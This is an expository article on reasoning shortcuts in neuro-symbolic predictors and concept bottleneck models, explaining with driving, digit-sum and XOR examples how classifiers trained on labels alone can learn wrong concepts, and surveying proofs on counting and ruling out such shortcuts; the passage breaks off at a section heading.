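# Recovering Ground-Truth Concepts from Labels Alone

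## Labels, concepts and what it means to learn the right ones

Some image classifiers work in two steps. A neural network first detects *concepts* (or attributes), which are properties that people have words for, such as a red light or a pedestrian. A second component then computes the answer, called the *label*, from these concepts. Engineers like this design because people can read the intermediate step. But concept annotations are expensive, so engineers often train the model on correct labels alone and expect it to learn the right concepts too.

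*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a car makes the right decisions from the wrong concepts. The car receives dashcam images and has to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Its network outputs "red light" for every pedestrian and never outputs "pedestrian". The car still stops for all pedestrians and all red lights, so nobody could find the mistake by watching only its driving. An autonomous ambulance, however, may pass a red light in an emergency if the road is clear of pedestrians. With the same network, it would mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive on towards them.

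The table works through the four possible scenes for this "merged" model and for a "swapped" one, which exchanges the two names.

| Scene | Car, either model | Merged output | Swapped output | Ambulance should | Merged ambulance | Swapped ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | go | neither | neither | go | go | go |
| Red light only | stop | red light | pedestrian | go | go | stop |
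| Pedestrian only | stop | red light | red light | stop | go | go |
| Both | stop | red light | both | stop | go | stop |

Explanations can also be wrong. If a passenger asks why the car stopped for a pedestrian, the explanation based on the concepts is a red light, though there is no red light in the picture. Engineers who use formal methods to check that the car always stops for pedestrians would only be checking that it stops for whatever activates the "pedestrian" output. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the field, grant that this isn't a problem for someone who wants only accurate labels under the original rule. It becomes a problem when people reuse or interpret the concepts.

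### The two parts of the model

The *concept extractor*, f, is the neural network that turns an input x into concept values. The *inference layer*, β, turns concept values into a label. In practice f outputs probabilities, so for one image it might give 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. Under *label supervision*, each training example is an image with its correct label, so f gets feedback only through β. *Concept supervision* adds the correct concept values for some or all images. Without concept supervision, the name "pedestrian" appears only in the engineers' rule, not in the training signal.

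A *neuro-symbolic predictor* has a learned f and a β that engineers fix in advance as logical rules. One well-known example is DeepProbLog, a programming language that joins neural networks to probabilistic logic. When the rule assigns one label to each concept vector (a complete set of concept values, c), the probability of a label is the sum of the probabilities of all the concept vectors that imply it:

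p(y | x) = Σ_c 1[β(c) = y] · p(c | x)

The bracketed term is 1 when c implies the label y and 0 otherwise. For the image above, three concept vectors imply "stop". If we treat the two concepts as independent, the probabilities of these vectors are 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for a red light only, 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for a pedestrian only and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for both. They add up to 0.92, which leaves 0.08 for "go". Training adjusts f to raise the logarithm of this sum for the correct labels. If f instead gave 0.2 for a red light and 0.9 for a pedestrian, the sum would still be 0.92, so the objective does not favour the true reading over the swapped one.

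Other designs use the rule differently. The *semantic loss* is a training penalty that grows as f puts more probability on concept vectors inconsistent with the correct label. *Logic tensor networks* replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and train f to satisfy the rule to the highest degree possible. *Abductive learning* runs the rule backwards from the correct label to find the consistent concept vector closest to f's prediction, then trains f on that vector as if it were an annotation. All four designs follow the same logic once f is certain of its concepts, so switching between them does not rule out a confident wrong assignment that yields correct labels.

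In *concept bottleneck models*, by contrast, β is learned. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained one model to predict ten clinical variables, such as the presence of bone spurs, from a knee x-ray, and then to predict a grade of arthritis from those variables. Another predicted 112 attributes, such as wing colour, from a photograph of a bird, and then used them to predict which of 200 species it was. They trained with concept annotations, and a user could correct a predicted concept by hand and see how the label changed. They noted that such corrections are meaningful only if the predicted concepts match the true ones. One of their training schemes minimises the label error plus λ times the concept error. As λ goes to zero, this becomes ordinary end-to-end training, and nothing in the loss requires the concepts to match their names.

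A learned β also allows *leakage*, where a concept's predicted value carries information about the label that is not in the named concept. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still lists this as a problem for bottleneck models trained end to end.

### What counts as a reasoning shortcut

G denotes the *ground-truth concepts*, the true properties of an image, and C denotes the *learned concepts*, the values that f assigns under the same names. A trained f induces a *concept remapping*, α, from G to C. If f outputs c for images whose true concepts are g, then α(g) = c. If f's outputs are uncertain or differ between images with the same true concepts g, α(g) is the average output over all those images. When f learns every concept correctly, α is the identity.

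A *reasoning shortcut* is a remapping other than the identity that f is able to learn and that satisfies

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

The merged driving model meets the condition. Its α maps "pedestrian only" to "red light only", and β returns "stop" for both. If β is also learned, wrong concepts combined with a wrong rule can still give correct labels. This is called a *joint reasoning shortcut*.

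"Shortcut" has an older meaning in machine learning that is easy to confuse with the one used here. In the older sense, a classifier might recognise cows by the grass behind them because the cows in its training photographs happened to stand on grass. It would then mislabel a cow on a beach, and adding beach photographs to the training set would penalise its reliance on grass. The merged driving model doesn't rely on a coincidence in the training data. It responds to the objects that determine the label, and it stops and goes correctly in all four scenes of the table. It would still score perfectly on a training set that covered every combination, with no labelling errors and a complete and correct rule.

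More data does help in some tasks. The overview by Marconato and colleagues describes a model that adds two handwritten digits, reading each image separately, and has only two training sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The model can get both right by reading 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. Once the training data also includes 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, only the correct reading fits all four sums. More images of the original sums would not have ruled out the wrong reading, because they contain no new combinations of digits. The driving task has no combinations left to add, because its rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike.

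### Two senses of disentanglement

Researchers often hope that "disentangled" concepts will be correct ones, and the word covers two separate things.

*Architectural disentanglement* means designing f to process each object in the input separately. With two digits side by side, this prevents f from assigning the left digit's value to the right one. It requires isolating the objects first, which is easy for two digits and hard for a street scene. Even then, f can give the values the wrong names. If the label is whether two bits differ, an f that processes each bit separately can output 1 for every 0 and 0 for every 1 and still get every label right.

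A trained model has *representational disentanglement* if each learned concept depends on at most one ground-truth concept. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) defines this property through interventions. If we hold one ground-truth concept fixed and change all the others, the learned concept that depends on it should not change.

The swapped model passes this test even though both of its output names are wrong, because its "red light" output depends only on pedestrians and its "pedestrian" output depends only on red lights. The merged model fails because its "red light" output responds to either object.

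In the same paper, Marconato and colleagues prove that disentanglement is weaker than what they call alignment. Alignment also requires each learned concept to rise or fall steadily with its true counterpart, so that a person who could vary the true concepts would see which name belongs to which output. A swap is harmless by that standard because the person can simply exchange the names. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, a swap is an error because the rule contains the names before training starts. It can be repaired, but matching the names to the outputs after training requires some annotated images. Renaming cannot repair the merged model, which no longer distinguishes a pedestrian from a red light.

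### From symbol grounding to reasoning shortcuts

The question is older than these models. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the *symbol grounding problem*, which asks how the symbols in a formal system could have meanings of their own, and not merely ones "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). He compared it to learning Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, where every definition leads to more symbols.

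As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out, Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem for purely symbolic systems and thought that a hybrid of symbolic and neural methods could solve it. In the scheme that *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) recounts, sensory categories ground a basic set of names, and symbolic composition builds everything else from them. A neuro-symbolic predictor has a similar structure, but as the driving example shows, it can still connect its symbols to the wrong things in the world. Harnad also distinguished *discrimination*, the ability to tell inputs apart, from *identification*, the ability to say what they are. On the 2026 overview's reading, a model with a reasoning shortcut discriminates between inputs well enough for its task but fails to identify them.

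Researchers came across wrong concepts in neuro-symbolic systems as early as 2018. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, a 2023 workshop paper by Marconato, Teso and Passerini, the general view was that the rule would guarantee good concepts and that any failures were "learning artifacts". They credit two 2023 papers with showing otherwise. One, by Li and colleagues, is on learning with logical constraints. The other, *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* by Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, introduced the term "reasoning shortcut". It also proved that a model reaches the highest possible likelihood exactly when, for each training example, every concept vector to which it gives any probability is consistent with the label. The true concepts meet this condition, but other concepts often do too.

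Marconato and colleagues came to the problem through continual learning, in which a model is trained on one task after another. In their example, the model must decide whether two objects share a colour. It learns grey and red correctly in the first task. When the second task introduces green and blue, the model can represent the four colours with only two concepts and still answer every question from both tasks correctly. The errors appear in a later task that shows the colours in new pairings.

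The paper with the driving example followed later in 2023. It defined a reasoning shortcut as a concept distribution that attains the maximum likelihood on the training set without matching the true one, and it traced shortcuts to four factors: the rule, the combinations of concepts in the data, the training objective and the architecture of f. It also showed how to count a task's deterministic shortcuts, in which α maps each combination of true concepts to a single concept vector. The 2026 overview applies the term to the remapping α instead of the extractor.

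### What proofs, experiments and real images can settle

Proofs can establish whether it is possible for a model trained on labels to have the wrong concepts. They typically assume unlimited data and an f that can represent any function, then identify which remappings of the concepts reach the best possible score. If only the identity does, a model that fits the labels perfectly has the right concepts. If others do too, training may still find the true concepts, but the proof doesn't establish which remapping it will find.

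Finding out which shortcuts gradient descent reaches in practice requires training models and checking what they learned. Digits, bits and simple shapes are useful for this because the researcher knows G exactly and can compare it with C for each image. It is less clear how far the results carry over to street scenes, since real scenes are messier and engineers often start from networks pretrained on other images.

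Tests on real photographs address this directly, but they need concept annotations, which make the "ground truth" less certain. For the bird photographs, Koh and colleagues replaced the individual annotations with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labeled every crow as having black wings. A model that correctly reported a brown wing on an unusual crow would therefore be marked wrong.

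## Proofs when the rule from concepts to labels is known

Label supervision is most likely to produce correct concepts when the rule is right, the labels contain no mistakes and data is unlimited. Researchers who prove theorems about reasoning shortcuts usually assume all three conditions and ask whether wrong concepts can still fit the data perfectly.

The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues lists the assumptions behind the proofs. An image must determine its true concepts. This assumption fails if a van hides the pedestrian. The label must depend on the image only through those concepts. This assumption fails if the drivers in the data also stopped for fallen trees and no concept covers trees. The rule β must give exactly one label for each concept vector. The concept extractor f can be any function from images to concept values, so the proofs don't account for the limits of real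 networks.

### Two concept vectors with one label

Let f* be the extractor that reads every concept correctly. Suppose β gives the same label to two different concept vectors, c and c′, and some training images have the true concepts c. Define another extractor, f, which outputs c′ for those images and agrees with f* on all the others. For the images on which they differ,

β(f(x)) = β(c′) = β(c) = β(f*(x)),

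so f gets every label right with wrong concepts. Since the extractor can be any function, f is one of the models that training could produce. More images don't help, because the equation holds for each image on its own. The concepts therefore lack *identifiability*: models that fit the data equally well disagree about them.

The construction fails if each label follows from exactly one concept vector, because a model that is certain of the correct label must put all its probability on that vector. Marconato and colleagues compare two rules for a pair of yes-or-no concepts. Under y = 2c₁ + c₂, the four concept vectors have the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3, so a model that predicts the labels perfectly must also predict the concepts perfectly. Under "c₁ or c₂", three vectors share the label 1, and a model can confuse them without getting the label wrong.

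A one-to-one rule needs at least as many label combinations as concept vectors, and few tasks have that many. The driving dataset used in Marconato and colleagues' 2023 paper has 21 yes-or-no concepts and four yes-or-no labels, so about two million concept vectors share at most 16 label combinations.

### Counting the shortcuts

A task with one wrong extractor has infinitely many, since f could output c′ for any subset of the images whose true concepts are c. In the same 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues therefore counted deterministic remappings instead, which send each combination of true concepts, g, to a single concept vector. Each of them corresponds to exactly one extractor on the training images: the average output for g can be a single certain vector only if f outputs that vector for practically every image with those concepts. The number of deterministic shortcuts is

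Σ_α 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1.

The sum runs over all deterministic remappings that the extractor can learn and counts those that preserve every training label. The final −1 removes the identity. If some combinations are missing from the training data, the count includes remappings that give wrong labels only on those combinations.

When the data contain every combination and f can learn any remapping, the sum becomes a product with one factor per label. A label shared by n concept vectors contributes nⁿ, because a remapping can send each of these vectors to any of the n. In the driving example, one concept vector means "go" and three mean "stop", so 1¹ × 3³ = 27 remappings preserve the labels. One is the identity, and the other 26 include the merged and swapped models. For the "move forward" and "stop" labels of the real driving dataset, Marconato and colleagues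 get 7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰, a number with 692 digits.

Each of the four factors behind reasoning shortcuts offers a way to shrink this count.

Engineers can strengthen the rule by requiring the model to predict a second label. Suppose a model applies the same extractor to both digit images in a pair and is trained only on the sums 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and 1 + 3 = 4. It can get all three right by reading 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4, and this is the only wrong reading that works. If the model must also predict the product, this reading fails on the second pair, because the correct product is 0 × 2 = 0 and the misread digits give 1 × 1 = 1.

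A second label does not always remove all the ambiguity, though. In the task with the two sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a model that exchanges 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 still gets both sums and both products right, because neither addition nor multiplication depends on order. The overview by Marconato and colleagues is therefore mistaken in presenting the product as enough to leave only the correct reading. A third label, for whether the left digit is larger, would exclude the exchange.

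The data matter because every additional combination of concepts is another equation that α must satisfy. Marconato and colleagues built a digit-sum task in which even digits appear only with even digits and odd digits only with odd ones. The even half contains the sums 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. If the model reads 4 as t, these sums force it to read 6 as 10 − t, 0 as t − 4, 8 as 12 − t and 2 as t − 2. All five values are digits when t is between 4 and 9, so there are six consistent readings, of which only t = 4 is correct. The odd half has six as well, which makes 36 readings and 35 shortcuts. (The paper gives seven per half, one more than the equations allow.)

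Changing the training objective can rule out remappings that the labels permit. One option is a reconstruction penalty, which requires a second network to rebuild the image from the predicted concepts. Two different scenes can no longer share a concept vector, so the number of possible remappings falls from nⁿ to n!, or from 27 to six in the driving example. The penalty rules out the merged model but not the swapped one, because the swapped model's two outputs still distinguish pedestrians from red lights. The proof also assumes that the variables for visual style contain no information about the concepts. Otherwise the second network could recover the pedestrian from the style variables, and the concepts could stay merged.

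Concept annotations also change the objective. In their 2023 workshop paper, Marconato and colleagues show that annotating v of the n vectors that share a label reduces the number of possible remappings from nⁿ to nⁿ⁻ᵛ, or to (n − v)! with perfect reconstruction. Annotating the pedestrian-only scene reduces the 27 driving remappings to nine, or to two with reconstruction. Without reconstruction, removing every shortcut requires annotating all three "stop" scenes. The number of annotated combinations needed grows in proportion to the number of possible combinations, which doubles with each added yes-or-no concept.

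### Exclusive-or with two bits and with three

The architecture of f determines which remappings enter the sum. Suppose the image shows two handwritten bits and the label is their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. Suppose also that the training data contain all four pairs of bits. With no restriction on f, α can send each of the four pairs to any of the four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 remappings. To preserve the label, α has to send the equal pairs, 00 and 11, to equal pairs and the unequal pairs, 01 and 10, to unequal pairs. Each pair then has two possible destinations, so 2⁴ = 16 remappings remain, and 15 of them are shortcuts. The table shows all 16. Its rows give where α sends the equal pairs, and its columns give where α sends the unequal pairs.

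| | 01 and 10 stay | 01 and 10 trade places | Both become 01 | Both become 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 and 11 stay | correct | exchanges left and right | merges unequal pairs | merges unequal pairs |
| 00 and 11 trade places | exchanges left and right, flips both bits | flips both bits | merges unequal pairs | merges unequal pairs |
| Both become 00 | merges equal pairs | merges equal pairs | merges all it can | merges all it can |
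| Both become 11 | merges equal pairs | merges equal pairs | merges all it can | merges all it can |

Suppose f processes each bit separately, so the left output depends only on the left bit and the right output only on the right bit. Each output can keep its bit, flip it, always be 0 or always be 1, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 candidates. Changing one input bit always changes the XOR, so a constant output would produce errors, and each output must either keep or flip its bit. If exactly one output flips its bit, every label is wrong. Both must therefore keep or both must flip, and flipping both is the only shortcut left.

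With three bits, unlike with two, it matters whether each position has its own network or all positions share one. The label is now the parity, which is 1 if the number of 1s is odd. An unrestricted extractor has 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 label-preserving remappings, and a reconstruction penalty reduces them to 4! × 4! = 576. If each bit has its own network, a model can flip any two of the three bits without changing the parity, which gives three shortcuts. If all three bits share one network, it must flip all of them or none. Flipping all three changes the parity, so only the correct reading remains.

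| Task | Unrestricted extractor | A separate network per bit | One shared network |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Parity of three bits | 65,536 | 4 | 1 |
| Parity of four bits | about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 8 | 2 |

The numbers in the table include the correct reading. Marconato and colleagues define disentanglement as a separate map for each concept, but their proof that disentangled extractors have no shortcuts on three-bit parity uses the same map at every position. With a shared map, two training examples are enough to rule out shortcuts. The parity of 000 forces the network to read 0 as 0, and the parity of 001 then forces it to read 1 as 1.

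Concepts are easier to recover from digit sums. If the data contain all 100 pairs of digits, an unrestricted extractor has about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ label-preserving remappings. A shared network has only one, because two equal digits d sum to 2d, which determines how the network classifies d. Separate networks for the left and right digits also have only one. Only 0 + 0 makes 0, so both networks must classify 0 correctly, and the sum of 0 and d then determines how each of them classifies d.

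Sharing a network makes sense for digits because every position holds the same kind of object, but a pedestrian and a red light are different kinds and need separate networks. Separate networks would leave no shortcuts in the driving example if engineers could first isolate the pedestrians and the traffic lights.

### Mixtures of shortcuts

The formula counts only deterministic remappings, so it leaves out models that split their probability between two readings. With probabilistic logic, as in DeepProbLog, any weighted average of two perfectly fitting extractors also fits perfectly, because it puts all its probability on vectors that imply the correct label. One deterministic shortcut is therefore enough to create infinitely many uncertain ones. For example, a model that gives 50% to "red light only" and 50% to "pedestrian only" whenever it sees a pedestrian still predicts "stop" with 100%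 probability.

Conversely, under the assumptions above, an uncertain extractor that fits perfectly is a weighted average of deterministic, label-preserving remappings. It can give probability only to concept vectors that imply the correct label, so picking one of these vectors at random for each g, with the extractor's probabilities, always produces such a remapping.

Marconato and colleagues note three limits to this result. One is that DeepProbLog usually predicts each concept independently, so it cannot represent some mixtures of concept vectors. If "red light" and "pedestrian" each have an independent probability of 0.5, there is a 0.25 chance that neither is present, so the probability of "stop" falls to 0.75. The model can still predict "stop" with certainty when it is certain of a red light and undecided about the pedestrian, because both resulting vectors imply "stop".

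Logic tensor networks behave differently because they use fuzzy logic. They compute the truth of "a or b" as a + b − ab, which gives 0.75 when both values are 0.5. An average of two perfect solutions can therefore score worse than either.

The third limit concerns rules that give labels only with some probability. Suppose drivers stop in half of the scenes of one type. A model could match that frequency by dividing its probability equally between a vector that always implies "stop" and one that always implies "go", although neither vector would fit on its own. Removing all the deterministic shortcuts would not remove this solution.

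Bortolotti and colleagues (2025), whose work also covers learned rules, identified a condition called *extremality* under which removing the deterministic shortcuts removes all the others. It requires that when two concept vectors have different most probable labels, any mixture of the two gives its most probable label a lower probability than at least one of the vectors gives to its own. DeepProbLog meets this condition. For example, the digits (0, 1) imply the sum 1 and the digits (0, 2) imply the sum 2, both with certainty, but a mixture of them gives both sums a probability below 1.

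Suppose an extractor can learn any remapping and there are no deterministic shortcuts. Suppose also that it fits perfectly while dividing its probability for some g between two vectors, c and c′. If both vectors implied the correct label, mapping g to one that differs from g and leaving everything else unchanged would be a deterministic shortcut, which contradicts the assumption. If they implied different labels, extremality would keep the model from being certain of the correct one, so it would not fit perfectly. The extractor must therefore be certain of a single vector for each g, and because there are no deterministic shortcuts, that vector is g.

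According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, extremality holds for probabilistic logic, the semantic loss and logic tensor networks with standard fuzzy operators. An inference layer that kept only the most probable concept vector would violate it. A 60:40 mixture of two concept vectors would then give the same certain label as the first vector alone, so training would not push f towards certainty about its concepts.

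### Zero label risk with unbounded concept risk

Counting the wrong solutions doesn't measure how wrong their concepts can be. Yang and colleagues (2024) compared two average losses, and the overview by Marconato and colleagues restates their results. The *label risk* is the average of −log p(y | x) for the correct label y, and the *concept risk* is the average of −log p(g | x) for the true concept vector g. Both are zero for a model that is certain and correct.

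Yang and colleagues measure how much a rule reveals about the concepts by its *knowledge complexity*, the number of concept vectors that a label rules out, averaged over the labels in the data. "Go" rules out three of the four concept vectors and "stop" rules out one, so if the four driving scenes are equally common, the average is (3 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5. The maximum is the number of concept vectors minus one, here 3, and a rule reaches it only if every label in the data leaves only one possible concept vector. Below this maximum, an unrestricted extractor can have zero label risk and an arbitrarily large concept risk.

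The driving example shows why. Suppose the model gives probability ε to "pedestrian only" and 1 − ε to "red light only" whenever it sees a pedestrian alone. Both concept vectors imply "stop", so the label loss is zero for every ε. The concept loss on those images is −log ε, which is about 4.6 for ε = 0.01 and about 13.8 for ε = 0.000001, and grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

The loss can grow without bound because it is logarithmic. It keeps rising as the model becomes more confident in the same mistake, even though the share of images with wrong concepts can't exceed 100%. Knowledge complexity doesn't depend on the extractor's architecture. If all 100 pairs of digits are equally common, the digit-sum rule has a knowledge complexity of 93.3 out of a possible 99. The theorem therefore applies, and an unrestricted extractor can get the digits badly wrong, but a shared extractor that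 fits every sum cannot.

### Learning guarantees for a shared extractor

Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) turned the argument about equal digits into a guarantee for models that are only approximately right. In the setting described in the overview by Marconato and colleagues, the input has k separate parts, such as digit images, and the same extractor reads each one. The rule is *k-unambiguous* if k copies of one concept value never give the same label as k copies of another. The sum of two digits has this property because the doubles 0, 2, 4, …, 18 are all different. The XOR of two bits lacks it because 00 and 11 both give 0. An extractor that flips every bit makes no label errors but gets every concept wrong.

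For k-unambiguous rules, the concept error is at most a constant times the k-th root of the label error, where both errors are now shares of wrong predictions. To see where the root comes from, let q be the share of digit images that are 1s the extractor reads as 7s. If the two images in a pair are drawn independently, both are misread 1s with probability q², and the model then predicts a sum of 14 instead of 2. The label error is therefore at least q², so q is at most the square root of the label error. If one label prediction in 10,000 is wrong, at most 1% of the images can be 1s misread as 7s.

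The same reasoning applies to k images and to any pair of concept values. If all k images show d and the extractor reads all of them as d′, the label must be wrong, because k copies of d′ give a different label from k copies of d. This happens with probability qᵏ, so q is at most the k-th root of the label error. With m concept values there are m(m − 1) ways to mistake one for another, and adding them up gives

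concept error ≤ m(m − 1) × (label error)^(1/k).

For ten digits the factor is 90, so this version of the bound is useless unless the label error is tiny. But the factor is fixed, so the concept error must go to zero as the label error does. The derivation also counts only the label errors that occur when all the images are misread in the same way. In a digit sum, misreading one digit and reading the other correctly also makes the answer wrong, so the real relationship is better than a square root. The square-root bound matters for rules under which a single mistake can leave the label unchanged. For example, if the label is the larger of two digits and one of them is a 9, reading the other as a 2 instead of a 3 doesn't change the label.

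Wang and colleagues also proved that a finite training set is enough if the class of extractors includes one that fits every label and the class has limited complexity, as measured by its Natarajan dimension. For any target error ε, an extractor that makes no mistakes on enough training examples will then have a concept error below ε with high probability. The sufficient number of examples grows roughly as 1/εᵏ, where k is the number of images per label. Halving ε therefore multiplies that number by about four for two images per label and by about 32 for five.

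The derivation depends on the independent draws. The task that keeps even and odd digits apart also uses addition and a shared extractor, but it has 35 shortcuts. Its training pairs never contain the same digit twice, and those are the pairs that would determine each digit.

### Unique solutions and the difficulty of checking for them

If equal pairs are missing, other combinations may still determine the concepts. He and Li (2025) treat each possible concept value as an unknown and each combination in the training data as a constraint. The model can learn the concepts if and only if this system has exactly one solution, a general criterion that the overview by Marconato and colleagues also reports. If there are several solutions, the concept error that remains after unlimited training depends on how much they differ. In the even half of the separated digit task, any two of the six solutions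 differ on all five digits, so a model that learns a wrong solution misreads every even digit.

Solving the whole system can take a lot of work. A possible quicker test is to swap two concept values, such as 2 and 3, and see whether any constraint breaks. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) proves that if the task has no shortcuts, every such swap must break a constraint, because otherwise the swapped reading would be a second solution.

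But passing the test doesn't prove that the solution is unique. Their counterexample has three symbols with the intended values 0, 1 and 2. The constraints require the second value to be one more than the first and the third to be one more than the second, counting modulo 3, so that 0 follows 2. The readings (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all satisfy them. The task passes because exchanging any two values in any of these readings breaks a constraint, but a model can still add one to all three values, modulo 3, without breaking any.

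Fixing the meaning of one symbol settles this task because it determines the others. In general, if there are s wrong readings and r concept values, identifying the right reading takes at least log_r(s + 1) questions about what a symbol means, rounded up. In another of the paper's tasks, four symbols have the intended values 0, 1, 2 and 3. The only constraints are that the first and last add up to 3 and that the middle two do as well, so eight one-to-one readings fit. The formula gives a minimum of two questions, and asking about the first and second symbols is enough.

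Takemura and colleagues consider only one-to-one readings in their theorems, which can hide shortcuts. In one of their examples, the digits are 0 to 4 and the sums are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The correct reading is the only one-to-one reading that fits these sums. But a network that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 also gets every sum right, and ordinary label training doesn't prevent it from reading two different digits as the same one. To certify this task as free of shortcuts, engineers would need an architecture or a training penalty that does.

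Even for one-to-one readings, no fast method is likely to work for every task. A single alternative reading proves that a shortcut exists, and a computer can check it quickly. But Takemura and colleagues show that deciding whether a task is shortcut-free is *coNP-complete*, meaning it is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Their proof turns an arbitrary formula into constraints whose alternative readings correspond one to one to the formula's solutions, so counting shortcuts is as hard as counting solutions. Finding the smallest set of extra constraints that removes all shortcuts is also hard in general. These results concern the worst case, and software can still check for shortcuts or estimate them in many practical tasks.

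### Perfect optima and actual training

The XOR of two bits has 15 shortcuts and one correct reading, but how often an unrestricted network goes wrong also depends on its starting weights and the training procedure, so the failure rate need not be 15 in 16. As Marconato and colleagues point out in their overview, different neuro-symbolic designs also produce different gradients while f is still uncertain, so training could lead them to different solutions.

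The assumption that f can be any function may also exaggerate the danger. In the first proof, f can give any output to any group of images, even if they look similar to images outside the group. A real network tends to treat similar images alike, and one pretrained on other photographs already separates some objects better than others. These tendencies could make the correct concepts easier to learn than most of the shortcuts in the count. They could also favour one particular shortcut, and the formula does not show which effect they have.

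Real models rarely fit their labels perfectly either. The counting and extremality results apply only to extractors that maximize the likelihood, so they don't directly cover a model with 98% label accuracy. The bound of Wang and colleagues does cover imperfect models, but only with a shared extractor and only for data like the training data. According to the overview, nobody has combined the two approaches into one theory. Some training penalties add to the problem. Smoothing, for instance, keeps f from becoming certain of any concept vector, which may prevent it from reaching the maximum likelihood.

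Training can also miss the correct concepts even when they are the only perfect solution. Gradient descent sometimes stops at a local optimum, a point where no small change improves the score even though a better solution exists. The overview describes logic tensor networks and abductive learning as more prone to this than methods based on probabilistic logic. In a task without shortcuts, a model stuck at such a point makes label errors that engineers can see.

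## Proofs and tests when the rule is learned as well

A fixed rule limits which concepts the extractor f can output while still predicting the labels correctly. In the driving example, f can't output "pedestrian" for a clear road, because the rule would turn that output into "stop". A concept bottleneck model learns the inference layer β from the same labels as f, so β can adapt to whatever f outputs.

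Suppose f and β together get every label right. Let ψ be any invertible recoding of the concept vectors, meaning that it never sends two vectors to the same one. Now let f′ output ψ(c) wherever f outputs c, and let β′ undo the recoding before it applies the old rule:

β′(f′(x)) = β(ψ⁻¹(ψ(f(x)))) = β(f(x)).

The driving example has four concept vectors and therefore 4! = 24 recodings. Only six of them fit the fixed rule, but a learned rule can undo all 24, so every label stays the same.

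A learned β also allows more ways to merge scenes. If β gives "go" to k of the four vectors, f can send the clear road to any of those k, and each of the three "stop" scenes to any of the other 4 − k, so each such rule has k(4 − k)³ extractors. Summing over all rules with k = 1, 2 and 3 gives 108 + 96 + 12 = 216 pairs of f and β that get all four scenes right, compared with 27 when the rule is fixed.

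### Which solutions count as correct

Some of the 216 pairs are harmless. The outputs of a model trained on labels alone have no names yet, so it would make no sense to demand that the first output be the red light. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, a 2025 conference paper, therefore accept a pair if it differs from the true one only in the order of the concepts and in how each concept codes its values. They call this the *intended semantics*:

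α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β\*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))).

Here β\* is the true rule, P reorders the concepts, and ψ now recodes each concept separately. The learned rule must undo both changes and give the right output for every concept vector, including those that never occur in training.

In the driving example, the two concepts can appear in either order and each can be coded in two ways, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 acceptable pairs. The swapped model is one of them, although it was a shortcut under the fixed rule. The other 208 pairs are joint reasoning shortcuts. One of them uses its first output for pedestrians and its second for scenes with exactly one of the two objects. All four scenes have different codes, and the rule "stop if either output is on" gets every label right. But the second output depends on both objects, so it doesn't match "red light" under any order or coding.

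Processing each object separately removes all 208. If the network that processes the pedestrian gives the same output whether or not one is present, a clear road and a road with only a pedestrian receive the same code, and β can't give them different labels. The same holds for the red light. Each output must therefore depend on its own object, and only the choice of which value means "present" is undetermined.

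### An odd sum with one combination missing

Bortolotti and colleagues' main example is a model that sees two handwritten digits and must predict 1 if their sum is odd and 0 if it is even. The training set contains even–even, odd–odd and odd–even pairs, but no even–odd pairs.

A wrong f can output 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. The table combines this f with the true rule and with a learned rule that subtracts the second output from the first.

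| Digits | In training? | Correct label | Outputs of f | True rule: (c₁ + c₂) mod 2 | Learned rule: c₁ − c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2 | yes | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7, 3 | yes | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7, 2 | yes | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 7 | no | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | −1 |

With the true rule, the model still predicts the correct labels despite merging the digits, even on the missing combination. When the rule is learned, the model fits all the training data but gives an answer for the missing combination that isn't a possible label. If β is a truth table that can output only 0 or 1, no training example affects the entry for (0, 1), so both values fit equally well. Making β ignore the order of the digits could fix this, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) would then share an entry.

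Learning the correct concepts does not guarantee learning the correct rule. A truth table for pairs of digits has 100 entries, and the training data omit the 25 in which an even digit is followed by an odd one. Even with a perfect f, 2²⁵ (about 34 million) different rules fit the training data, and only one of them is right for every pair.

### How many joint shortcuts there are

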